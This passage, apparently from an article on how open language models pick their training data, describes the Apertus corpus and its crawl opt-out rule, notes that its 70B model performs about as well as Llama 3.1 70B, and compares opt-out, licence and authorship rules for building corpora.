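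Apertus, which Swiss public research institutions released the same year, has a looser rule. Its developers documented about 15 trillion tokens of public data and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. In their tests before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B. Neither corpus was designed for safety-critical work, and requiring developers to identify who wrote each page would probably exclude much more text than a rule about licences or opt-outs.
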